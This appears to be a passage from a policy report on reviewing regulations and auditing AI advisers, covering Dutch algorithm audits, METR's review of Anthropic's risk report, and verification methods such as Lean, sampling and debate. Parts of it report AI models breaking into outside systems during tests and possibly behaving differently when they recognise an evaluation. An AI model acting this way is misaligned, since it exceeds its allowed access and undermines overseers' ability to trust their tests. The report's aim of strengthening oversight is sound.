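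The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) covers three cases: the first omnibus package, laws against migrant smuggling, and changes to farm policy. The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings in how the Commission prepared them amounted to maladministration. The Commission's rules allowed exceptions for urgency without defining it. Officials had treated the leadership's political priorities as urgent in one case, geopolitical trends in another and farmers' protests in the third, a usage so broad that the leadership could declare anything urgent.

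The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the omnibus package. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission published its evidence supporting the farm law only after legislators had approved the law.

The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act quickly, and promised to record and explain future exceptions. In April 2026 it listed the factors it would use to judge urgency, including "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho called that too vague. She was also unconvinced by a three-month deadline for publishing the evidence, since legislators can pass an urgent law in that time. She closed the cases in June but will watch how the Commission applies its revised rules.

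That list was part of a wider reform. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) commits it to writing more impact assessments but limiting each to the most important effects. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Communication*, the board will look at a broader set of proposals but formally grade only major initiatives. For "targeted" ones, which don't change a law's main goals, it will make recommendations instead. Many simplification measures could fall into that category.

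Critics with different politics dislike the reform. The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for fairer access to policymakers, objects that it does nothing to strengthen the board's independence or mandate. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, published by a network of free-market think tanks, supports simpler laws but fears that the emphasis on speed will weaken assessments that already omit too much. The Commission was still revising its detailed rules in October 2026, when Kergueno and colleagues warned that a single commissioner could exempt proposals from consultation.

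### Evidence on whether review improves rules

It is easier to show that review changes rules than that it improves them. In *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003), the Government Accountability Office examined 85 drafts from nine health, safety and environmental agencies and judged that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Some of those changes may have made rules cheaper and others may have weakened them, but the study did not add up the gains and losses to the public.

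Studies of the analysis behind the rules give mixed results. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency from 1982 to 1999, all written while OIRA was reviewing such work. Most gave no figure for net benefits, and quality did not clearly rise over the period. Ellig and Fike (2016) compared the quality of analyses for major rules with the procedures agencies had followed, and concluded that giving OIRA a larger role and more resources would probably improve the analysis. But their evidence is correlational, and agencies that take analysis seriously may also cooperate more with OIRA.

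Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) provides more direct evidence because it publishes grades from before and after its scrutiny. It rated 70% of departments' assessments fit for purpose when first submitted and 95% by the end, so about 30 of the 122 assessments improved enough to pass. Because the committee grades both versions itself, the figures show that departments did what it asked, but not whether this led to better regulation.

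Departments also do not necessarily learn from years of review. In Sweden, about 60% of impact assessments used to be acceptable, but the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) puts the share at 41% for 2025, when the council issued a record 252 opinions. Standards at the ministries may have slipped, or the council may have become stricter.

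A convincing study would compare how similar rules turned out with and without review, which is difficult because reviewers concentrate on the most important and disputed rules. The American order of 2025 allows a partial test, comparing the independent agencies' rules from before and after OIRA began reviewing them. However, the agencies' leadership and priorities changed at about the same time, which could also explain any difference.

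So far, the evidence supports only the claim that review leads departments to fix visible faults in a particular document if they must submit it and someone can send it back.

### Drafting regulations with AI

The US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of cars, aircraft and pipelines, has planned to use AI to write much of its regulation. ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026), which draws on department records and interviews with six staff members, reports that the department demonstrated Google's AI model Gemini to its rule writers in December 2025. The presenter reportedly told the more than 100 employees who attended that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

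Leaders at the department wanted speed, and Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, as saying that "we don't need the perfect rule" and that "good enough" would do. Staff told ProPublica they were deeply sceptical, because writing a rule can require decades of experience with the subject, the statutes and the case law. Some outside experts thought Gemini could save time as a research assistant if people supervised it closely and the department was open about using it.

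During the demonstration, Gemini produced a draft notice of a proposed rule within minutes. But Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that the output often lacked text that the law requires for the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the binding rules. Any experienced lawyer would catch the omission, and newer models may not make it.

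According to *Wildly irresponsible*, an article on ProPublica's findings, staff heard that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad" and that Gemini can produce it. This should worry a reviewer more, because the preamble is where an agency gives its evidence, answers objections and explains why it rejected other options. OIRA reads it to judge the reasoning, and so do courts when somebody challenges the rule. If a model writes a plausible justification after officials have chosen the rule, the reviewer will be assessing an argument that played no part in the decision.

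Some preambles written by people have the same fault. But officials sometimes discover that their case is weak while writing 50 pages to justify it, and they may never find out if a model writes those pages for them.

### What a reviewer of AI advice should check

Reviewers have always judged the care behind a document partly by its writing. They took a muddled summary or a missing section as a sign that the author had rushed, and a clear account of the options as a sign that someone had thought about them. Neither inference works when a language model wrote the text.

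Checklists are less useful for judging assessments written by AI. Saravakos reports that 62% of the impact assessments for EU directives issued from 2022 to 2024 described economic impacts, and that 61% assessed financial or administrative costs. These percentages are informative when people write the assessments, because a missing section usually means missing analysis. An AI system would include every section on the list whether or not it had analysed anything. It could also make the document longer with almost no extra effort, and Bruegel already complains of assessments that run to hundreds of pages.

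The reviewer should therefore spend less time on the prose and more on what supports it, beginning with the sources. Confirming that a reference exists takes a minute, but the reviewer also has to open it and see whether it supports the claim. If 5% of the references in a long report do not support their claims, a random sample of 20 would catch at least one of them 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). To have a 95% chance of catching one, the reviewer would need to open 59, which would take about two working days at 15 minutes each. It makes sense to check every reference that the recommendation depends on and to sample the rest.

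A real source can still be poor evidence. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) reports that the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that many evaluations relied on the opinions of small, self-selected groups. A model that summarises such opinions as "stakeholders support the measure" misleads the reader even if it cites the source correctly.

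To check calculations, the reviewer should ask for the spreadsheet or code, run it, and then change one input at a time. Suppose the AI system in the road charge example also advises spending £400 million now on mileage records to save £1 billion in 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the saving is worth £412 million today and the project just passes. At 3.5%, long the UK Treasury's standard rate, the saving is worth £356 million and the project fails. The recommendation would depend on a half-point difference in a rate given in an appendix, and reading the main text would not reveal this. The reviewer also needs the calculations for the rejected options.

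Sending advice back may have less effect on an AI system than on a department. Officials who receive a negative opinion lose weeks and have to explain the delay to a minister, so they have a reason to do better work the first time. An AI system can return a revised version in minutes that answers every criticism in the text without changing the calculations. The reviewer should compare the numbers in the two versions before reading the new text, and should publish the grades for both the first and last versions, as the British committee does in its totals.

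A checking body would also have far more to read. The European board reviewed 58 files in 2023, little more than one a week, and a ministry with an AI adviser could produce that many in a day. The body would have to be selective, and the Commission's experience is a strong argument against letting the ministry decide what is exempt. OIRA's rules are a better model because review is automatic above a fixed sum and the reviewer can call in anything below it. If ministers have to act before the body can finish, they should publish the AI system's evidence and calculations on the day they announce the decision, so that others can start checking.

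## Auditing the AI system that produced the advice

A reviewer can find faults in a recommendation by reading it, but can't tell whether the system would have answered differently an hour later or for a minister from another party. A checking body has to examine the system itself to find that out. National audit offices, also called supreme audit institutions, have some experience with this, having audited algorithms that governments use to award benefits, send out traffic fines and screen passport photographs.

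### What an audit office examines

Five European audit offices wrote a guide to auditing machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. As INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* explains, Norway's office worked on it with data scientists from the Finnish, German, Dutch and British offices because public auditors had little guidance. The guide draws on audits of ordinary software and pilot audits of machine learning, and includes a catalogue for auditors to work through, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, the German audit office.

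The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) held a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits, and then published its own framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor using both guides would ask roughly the following questions.

| Area | What the auditor wants to know | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
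| Purpose and legal basis | What is the algorithm for, and does the law allow that use? | The decision to build or buy it, and the statute |
| Data | Are the data accurate, lawful to use and representative of the people affected? | Samples of the records |
| Performance | How often is the output wrong, and how many errors are acceptable? | Tests on cases with known answers |
| Bias | Does the algorithm make more mistakes about some groups than others? | Error rates for each group |
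| Security | Who can see or change the algorithm and its data? | Access lists and logs of changes |
| Human oversight | Can an official overrule the output, and does anyone ever do so? | The number of times officials overruled it |
| Records | Could someone reconstruct a decision from last year? | Stored inputs, outputs and versions |

An auditor can answer most of these questions without knowing how the algorithm works internally. Performance and bias are harder to assess because the auditor needs cases with known answers. The right amount for a housing benefit can be worked out from the rules, but a policy recommendation rarely has a right answer to compare it with.

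Both guides first appeared before ChatGPT, the white paper in 2020 and the American framework in 2021. GAO has kept the framework's four principles, and its *Artificial intelligence* suggests that the same practices could guide AI use at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand and Hoffmann, 2025) proposes a newer framework for audit offices that also covers generative AI.

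The National Audit Office's white paper *How to audit artificial intelligence models* lists among its main concerns that developers often aim for a good score on a numerical measure and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. Public bodies that lack the skills to build a system also tend to buy a finished one, which they may not understand well enough to run properly.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

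Government algorithms have had more scrutiny in the Netherlands than in most countries. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that government algorithms that predict or prescribe were still in development and had so far had little effect on private citizens. But it also found that departments had designed their algorithms around the government's interests and had taken little account of ethics beyond privacy. The Court wanted citizens to be able to understand an algorithm and to know where to object.

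The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covers algorithms used by the agencies that carry out policy. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many public organisations. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ordinary IT controls and ethics. The Court then applied it to nine simple and complex algorithms, some of which only helped officials while others made part of the decision automatically.

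| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks that benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
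| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed several, with no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals have already registered | Failed several, with no agreement on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed several, with no way to verify the results independently |
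| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decides which firms qualify for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Three organisations met every requirement, and the six that failed all did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The most common fault was a basic security lapse that has little to do with artificial intelligence. It would matter just as much for an AI adviser, because a ministry that does not know who can edit its system's standing instructions cannot tell who influenced the advice.

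The photograph algorithm is the case most like that of a ministry that buys its AI from a company, because the identity office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management. The office could not confirm for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly. The Court said this could lead to discrimination, for instance if the software wrongly rejected more pictures of people with darker skin. The office had not assessed the consequences for data protection either.

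The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the faults and to report to parliament before the summer. The police and the migration service responded less willingly. The Court called their replies particularly worrying and urged the responsible minister to step in. It also warned against switching algorithms off too readily. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

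Nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole government. Even if the Court had picked them at random, six failures out of nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of faults auditors find and that an ordinary agency can meet the requirements.

### Finding the systems to audit

An audit office needs to know which AI systems a government uses, but governments often don't know themselves. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations what AI they were using or had used, and they reported 433 systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) adds that 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of around half of the systems. They had entered only 5%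 in the official register of algorithms, so anyone relying on the register would have missed about 410 systems.

NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) describes the 120 as a minimum, presumably because the organisations supplied the count themselves. At nine audits a year, the Court would need 13 years to examine all 120 systems.

The 2022 audit gave every agency a public list of what to check, but publishing the list did not ensure that agencies used it, and problems have continued since. In February 2026, inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry criticised the probation service for using faulty software to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) presents the case as another in a series of Dutch rows over algorithms.

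American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI, which give auditors a better starting point. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examined the inventories of 11 agencies and found 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI grew much faster, from 32 to 282. Agencies told GAO that they struggled to comply with federal policies, get enough technical resources and funding, and keep their own rules up to date. GAO studied how agencies manage AI and did not test the generative systems' answers.

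### What changes when a ministry buys a general-purpose model

The Dutch fines algorithm does one job, and the agency that uses it can give an auditor the data and show how it works. A general-purpose language model can do almost any written task. The company that trained it usually keeps the training data secret, so the auditor cannot check whether the data were accurate or balanced, or whether they contained the cases used to test the model.

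Companies also change their models often. An audit can take a year, and by then the ministry may have moved to a model the auditor never saw. Small updates can alter answers too, even if the product keeps its name.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. It chooses each word partly at random, so two runs may diverge early and end with different recommendations. The answer also depends on the wording of the question, the standing instructions that the ministry or the company has added, and any documents the model finds in a search. An audit is therefore incomplete unless it covers the setup in which officials use the model.

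A company's general description of its safeguards does not show how they work in a particular setup. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses filters meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but a customer who knew only that the models had such filters would not have suspected it.

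An auditor can do little about the secret training data. But the most important questions about a piece of advice concern what the system did when an official asked for it, and the ministry can record that.

### The records and tests an auditor needs

The auditor should start by identifying the exact version of the model and its settings, because a product name may cover several versions. The ministry also needs the company to keep old versions available for a time so that the auditor can repeat earlier runs.

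The full prompts and tool logs come next. The prompts include the standing instructions as well as the official's question. The tool logs show what the system searched for, which pages it opened and what calculations it ran. In the invented road charge case, the log might show that the system copied its inflated mileage figure from an unreliable website, or that it never looked the figure up. Asking the system afterwards is a poor substitute, because it would write a new explanation that may not match what happened.

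The logs must be complete, as Anthropic's experience shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator.

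Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as serious as those four. An auditor given only the original 141,000 transcripts could not have known about the fourth incident, and the company looked again because an outsider had asked for the records.

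The auditor should also see which options the system considered. The written advice on the road charge compares three options, but the log might show that the system also looked at charging only electric cars and dropped that option because an official had told it to focus on replacing fuel duty. That would point to a fault in the instructions. If the log showed no dropped options, that would prove less, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer.

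Finally, the auditor should run the system again with the original question and with its political wording reversed. One version might say that the request comes from a centre-left government and the other from a centre-right one, with everything else the same. The revenue estimate should not depend on who is asking. The recommendation may reasonably change if ministers state a different goal, such as cutting pollution instead of helping drivers, so the auditor must keep the goal the same when changing the party.

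### A worked test of consistency

Suppose the auditor asks the same version of the system the original question about fuel duty 20 times, each time in a new session.

| Recommendation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Replace fuel duty with a charge on all cars and vans | 14 |
| Keep fuel duty and charge only electric cars | 4 |
| Keep fuel duty and raise it | 2 |

The ministry received the most common answer, which appeared in 70% of the runs, but two officials who asked the same question would have got different advice almost half the time. The 20 runs form 190 pairs, and both runs recommend the same policy in only 98 of them (91 pairs for the first option, 6 for the second and 1 for the third). Twenty runs are also too few to estimate the true share for the first option precisely, and it could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

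If one run in ten recommends raising fuel duty, an official who wants that answer has a 65% chance of getting it within ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The ministry should therefore have to log every run, including the ones it did not use.

For the political test, the auditor runs each version of the question 20 times. Suppose the system recommends the charge on all cars 15 times for the centre-left government and 7 times for the centre-right one. If the party made no difference, a gap of eight or more in either direction would occur by chance about once in 40 tests, so the party probably affects the recommendation. A result of 12 to 10 could easily occur by chance. With only one run of each version, the auditor could not distinguish bias from ordinary variation, and would probably accuse some unbiased systems and clear some biased ones.

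Auditors could run these tests on the system without causing the resentment an official might feel, and 60 runs cost little compared with an independent estimate of the revenue. However, the tests measure only consistency. A system that omits the VAT on fuel duty in every run would score as perfectly consistent despite being wrong each time.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of the company's own safety assessment and says that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. The auditor should therefore take questions from the ministry's real requests and run them through the ministry's normal setup.

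### METR's review of a developer's claims

Public auditors have not yet examined an advanced AI company in this depth. The nearest example is the review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems. The review covers the danger from AI models rather than the quality of policy advice, but the reviewer faces a similar difficulty, because the company making claims about a complex system also holds most of the evidence on its own computers.

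The report runs to 186 pages and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, as the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The first is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Its argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review by Claude, which hardly counts as outside scrutiny because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

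Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

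The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. The reasons behind a rating matter because one based on limited capabilities will become outdated as the models improve, while one based on good safeguards might last longer. A rating of "low" with no explanation would hide which of these it rests on. A heading in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) included both points, saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

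METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could learn of this conclusion from METR, but they could not examine the examples and decide whether METR had judged them fairly.

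The reviewers' access was limited too. They relied solely on the internal report, so they could not check it against logs or run their own tests for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits after the company's comments and state that their conclusions did not change. An earlier review, of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, also depended on privileged access. For that review, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out.

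The terms then improved: on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company computers, desks, and almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Greater access produced stronger findings, but readers could check less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November METR used extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October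 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers move faster.

Sensitivity is a legitimate reason to withhold information, and it would come up in any audit of a commercial AI adviser. But outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the information is without seeing it. METR dealt with this as well as it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it was and was not free to discuss. Much of the hidden evidence was open to interpretation, and the public cannot find out whether a second expert might have read it differently.

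A public auditor could do better on this point than a private group by giving the confidential evidence to a parliamentary committee, or to a second auditor bound by the same secrecy, and then publishing whether that reviewer agreed with its conclusions. The auditor would still need a right to see the evidence. A ministry is best placed to secure that right before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale. The contract should cover the exact version of the AI system, notice of changes, complete logs and the auditor's freedom to publish conclusions. The Dutch identity office had not agreed with its contractor on who was responsible for what, and then found that it could not check its own algorithm.

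## Checking advice from a system more capable than the checker

Even with complete logs and a right to run tests, a checking body may face a system that is better at policy analysis than anyone on its staff. The body can still be useful, just as a tax inspector can catch a mistake by an accountant who knows more tax law. A weaker checker can verify a particular claim by a stronger adviser under two conditions. The checker must be able to test the claim with its own people and tools, and false claims must rarely pass the test, even if the adviser knows what the test is.

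### Where checking is easier than finding

Some problems meet both conditions. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. The gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it widens as the numbers grow, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption depends on this gap. Most researchers believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved it.

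Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released, a few hours apart, AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by multiplying and adding its entries in a set pattern. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proof the most important result of the year in its field, at least for now.

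Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to lecture notes from MIT, the only part of Lean anyone has to trust is its kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid. The notes class everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that others can export a proof and check it independently. A simple program can therefore check the work of a system far better at mathematics than the people who wrote the program. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies these proofs well beyond the standard that journals normally require.

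People can sometimes do the checking themselves. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. The three researchers who wrote it up say that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model, and that they carefully verified the argument before simplifying it. That check needed specialists in the subject, and a policy checking body will have specialists in only a few of the subjects it covers.

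*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that Lean can certify the wrong theorem if someone has mistranslated the statement from ordinary language. A mathematician therefore still has to read the formal statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

### Why most policy claims have no such checker

Translation is a bigger problem in policy. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but policy disputes are mostly about the premises. For example, the claim that a road charge will raise £24 billion can be written as 400 billion miles multiplied by 6p a mile. Lean would confirm the arithmetic, but the claim would still be wrong because the mileage figure is too high.

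Of the claims a checker has to sort, only calculations can be verified almost mechanically, as proof-checking software verifies a proof. A causal claim can even be harder to check than to make. An AI system can write in a few seconds that a road charge would cut traffic by 7% and cite a foreign study, but an economist may need a week to discover that traffic in the area studied was already falling before the charge began. A more capable system would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to find.

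A checking body has to combine several methods, because each covers only some of the claims. It can run calculations in software it trusts, check a random sample of claims, keep a record of forecasts, and use other AI systems as assistants.

### Running calculations on a trusted engine

A rules engine is a program that applies the written rules of a tax or benefit to a household's details. It is deterministic, so the same details always produce the same amount. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) counts only about a dozen American tax engines ever built. PolicyEngine offers one for taxes and benefits, which *policyengine* (Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes as a microsimulation model. This kind of model applies the rules to a sample of households and adds up the results to estimate what a reform would cost and who would gain or lose. The code is public, so outsiders can inspect it.

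A checking body could require an AI adviser to send every tax and benefit calculation to an approved engine. The body would have to examine the engine thoroughly once and then check only the inputs to each calculation.

Without an engine, AI models used to be bad at this work. In mid-2025, the best ones tested in *TaxCalcBench* got less than a third of a set of simplified American tax returns right. They have improved a great deal since. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests how accurately models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households, with 18 different outputs. The models work alone, using only what they learned in training, as PolicyEngine explains in its notes on the project. These were some of the 46 models on the list on 30 September 2026:

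| Model | Released in 2026 | Exact answers | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 95.0% | $0.027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 September | 93.7% | $0.067 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 92.1% | $0.002 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September | 91.7% | $0.126 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 90.6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 84.0% | $0.067 |

GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol and scored 4.4 points lower, so a ministry that updated its model automatically could have made its advice less accurate. Scores also depend on how the test is run. The test format switched off extended reasoning in Claude Opus 5, and the model scored 90.0% when PolicyEngine reran it with reasoning allowed.

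A score of 95% is still too low for an official estimate. If each of 18 amounts had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 18 would be right for only 40% of households (0.95¹⁸ = 0.40). The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in complicated cases. But clustered errors can distort a national total more. A $300 annual error for one type of family would change the estimated cost of a reform by $3 billion a year if there were 10 million such families.

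PolicyBench cannot show how much an engine would help, because its answer key comes from PolicyEngine. A model that entered every household correctly into PolicyEngine would automatically score 100%. The benchmark measures agreement with the engine, so if the engine got the law wrong, a model that applied the law correctly would lose marks. Before approving an engine, a checking body should compare the engine's results with real tax assessments and benefit awards, and with those of a second engine written by different people.

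An approved engine can still receive the wrong inputs. Columbia DAPLab tests whether AI models detect missing facts in a tax case. The model receives some of the facts, and a simulated taxpayer has the rest and answers only the specific question asked. A model that doesn't detect the gap may invent a fact, and an engine would then use it to calculate an exact but unreliable amount.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tested models on questions about US food benefits. In June 2026 the best model answered 71.7% correctly, and how well models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had saturated, so newer models may do much better. The result still suggests that a checking body should check both whether and how the system used the engine.

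An engine could calculate what each driver would pay under the road charge at a given mileage, but the mileage, and how far the charge would reduce it, would have to come from another source.

### Checking a random sample

A checker with limited time can pick claims at random and examine those thoroughly. If a share *p* of all claims is wrong and the checker examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

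1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The number of checks needed to be fairly sure of finding an error rises quickly as the adviser gets better.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

If the checker finds nothing wrong in a random sample of 59 claims, the true error rate is probably below 5%. That is useful evidence about how careful the system was, but very weak evidence about any particular claim. Suppose the road charge advice contains 400 claims and the only false one is the mileage figure, on which the whole revenue estimate depends. The sample has a 15% chance of including it. As with references, the checker should therefore use sampling only for claims that could not change the recommendation. It should draw the sample after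 it receives the advice, so that nobody can know in advance which claims will be checked.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every error they look at. If staff miss four errors in ten, they can detect errors in only 3% of the advice when the true error rate is 5%, and they need 99 checks instead of 59. If they lack the knowledge to recognise an error at all, no sample is large enough. A very capable adviser will probably have removed the errors that ordinary staff could spot, so a higher proportion of the remaining errors will be ones they can't.

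### Keeping score of forecasts

A checking body can see whether a prediction came true without understanding how the forecaster reached it. It could require AI advisers to attach a probability to every forecast, and publish how well they did. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

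| Invented forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers cancel the next rise in fuel duty | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Inflation is below 3% in December | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The new mileage checks start on time | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The Brier score here is 0.35, worse than answering 50% every time, even though two of the three forecasts favoured the correct outcome. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily, which suits policy advice because ministers are more likely to act on a confident forecast.

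Three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Suppose a system gave 20 separate events an 80% chance each, so about 16 should have happened. If only 14 did, that could easily be bad luck, but if only 12 did, the system was probably overconfident. A forecaster whose probabilities were right would see 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

AI systems have become good at forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters did better than the best AI model, GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would match the group around late 2026. Far more capable models have come out since, and they may already do so.

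A ministry needs more specific evidence than a record of general forecasting ability. An estimate of a new tax's effects depends on how households will respond, and a system that predicts elections well could predict those responses badly. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models as predictors of household economic behaviour. A checking body would want a separate record of this kind for each type of forecast it relies on.

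A track record is least useful for the biggest decisions. The forecast that fuel duty revenue will halve during the 2030s can't be scored for at least ten years, and by then the ministry will have replaced the system many times. A forecast of a rejected policy's effects can never be scored. If nobody has tried a policy before, the system may have no record on similar ones. An excellent record of forecasting inflation a year ahead would be weak evidence that the system can predict the effects of abolishing fuel duty.

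A system's forecasting record can also mislead if the system chooses its own questions. The system could raise its average score by adding dozens of easy forecasts, such as "the main rate of VAT will not change next month". The checking body should write the questions and put the same ones to every system, which also makes the scores comparable.

### Using AI to check AI

The body could also use AI systems to help its staff check the advice. In debate, a well-studied method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, because the opponent will point out the false answer's flaws.

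In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Few policy arguments have a text like this that settles them.

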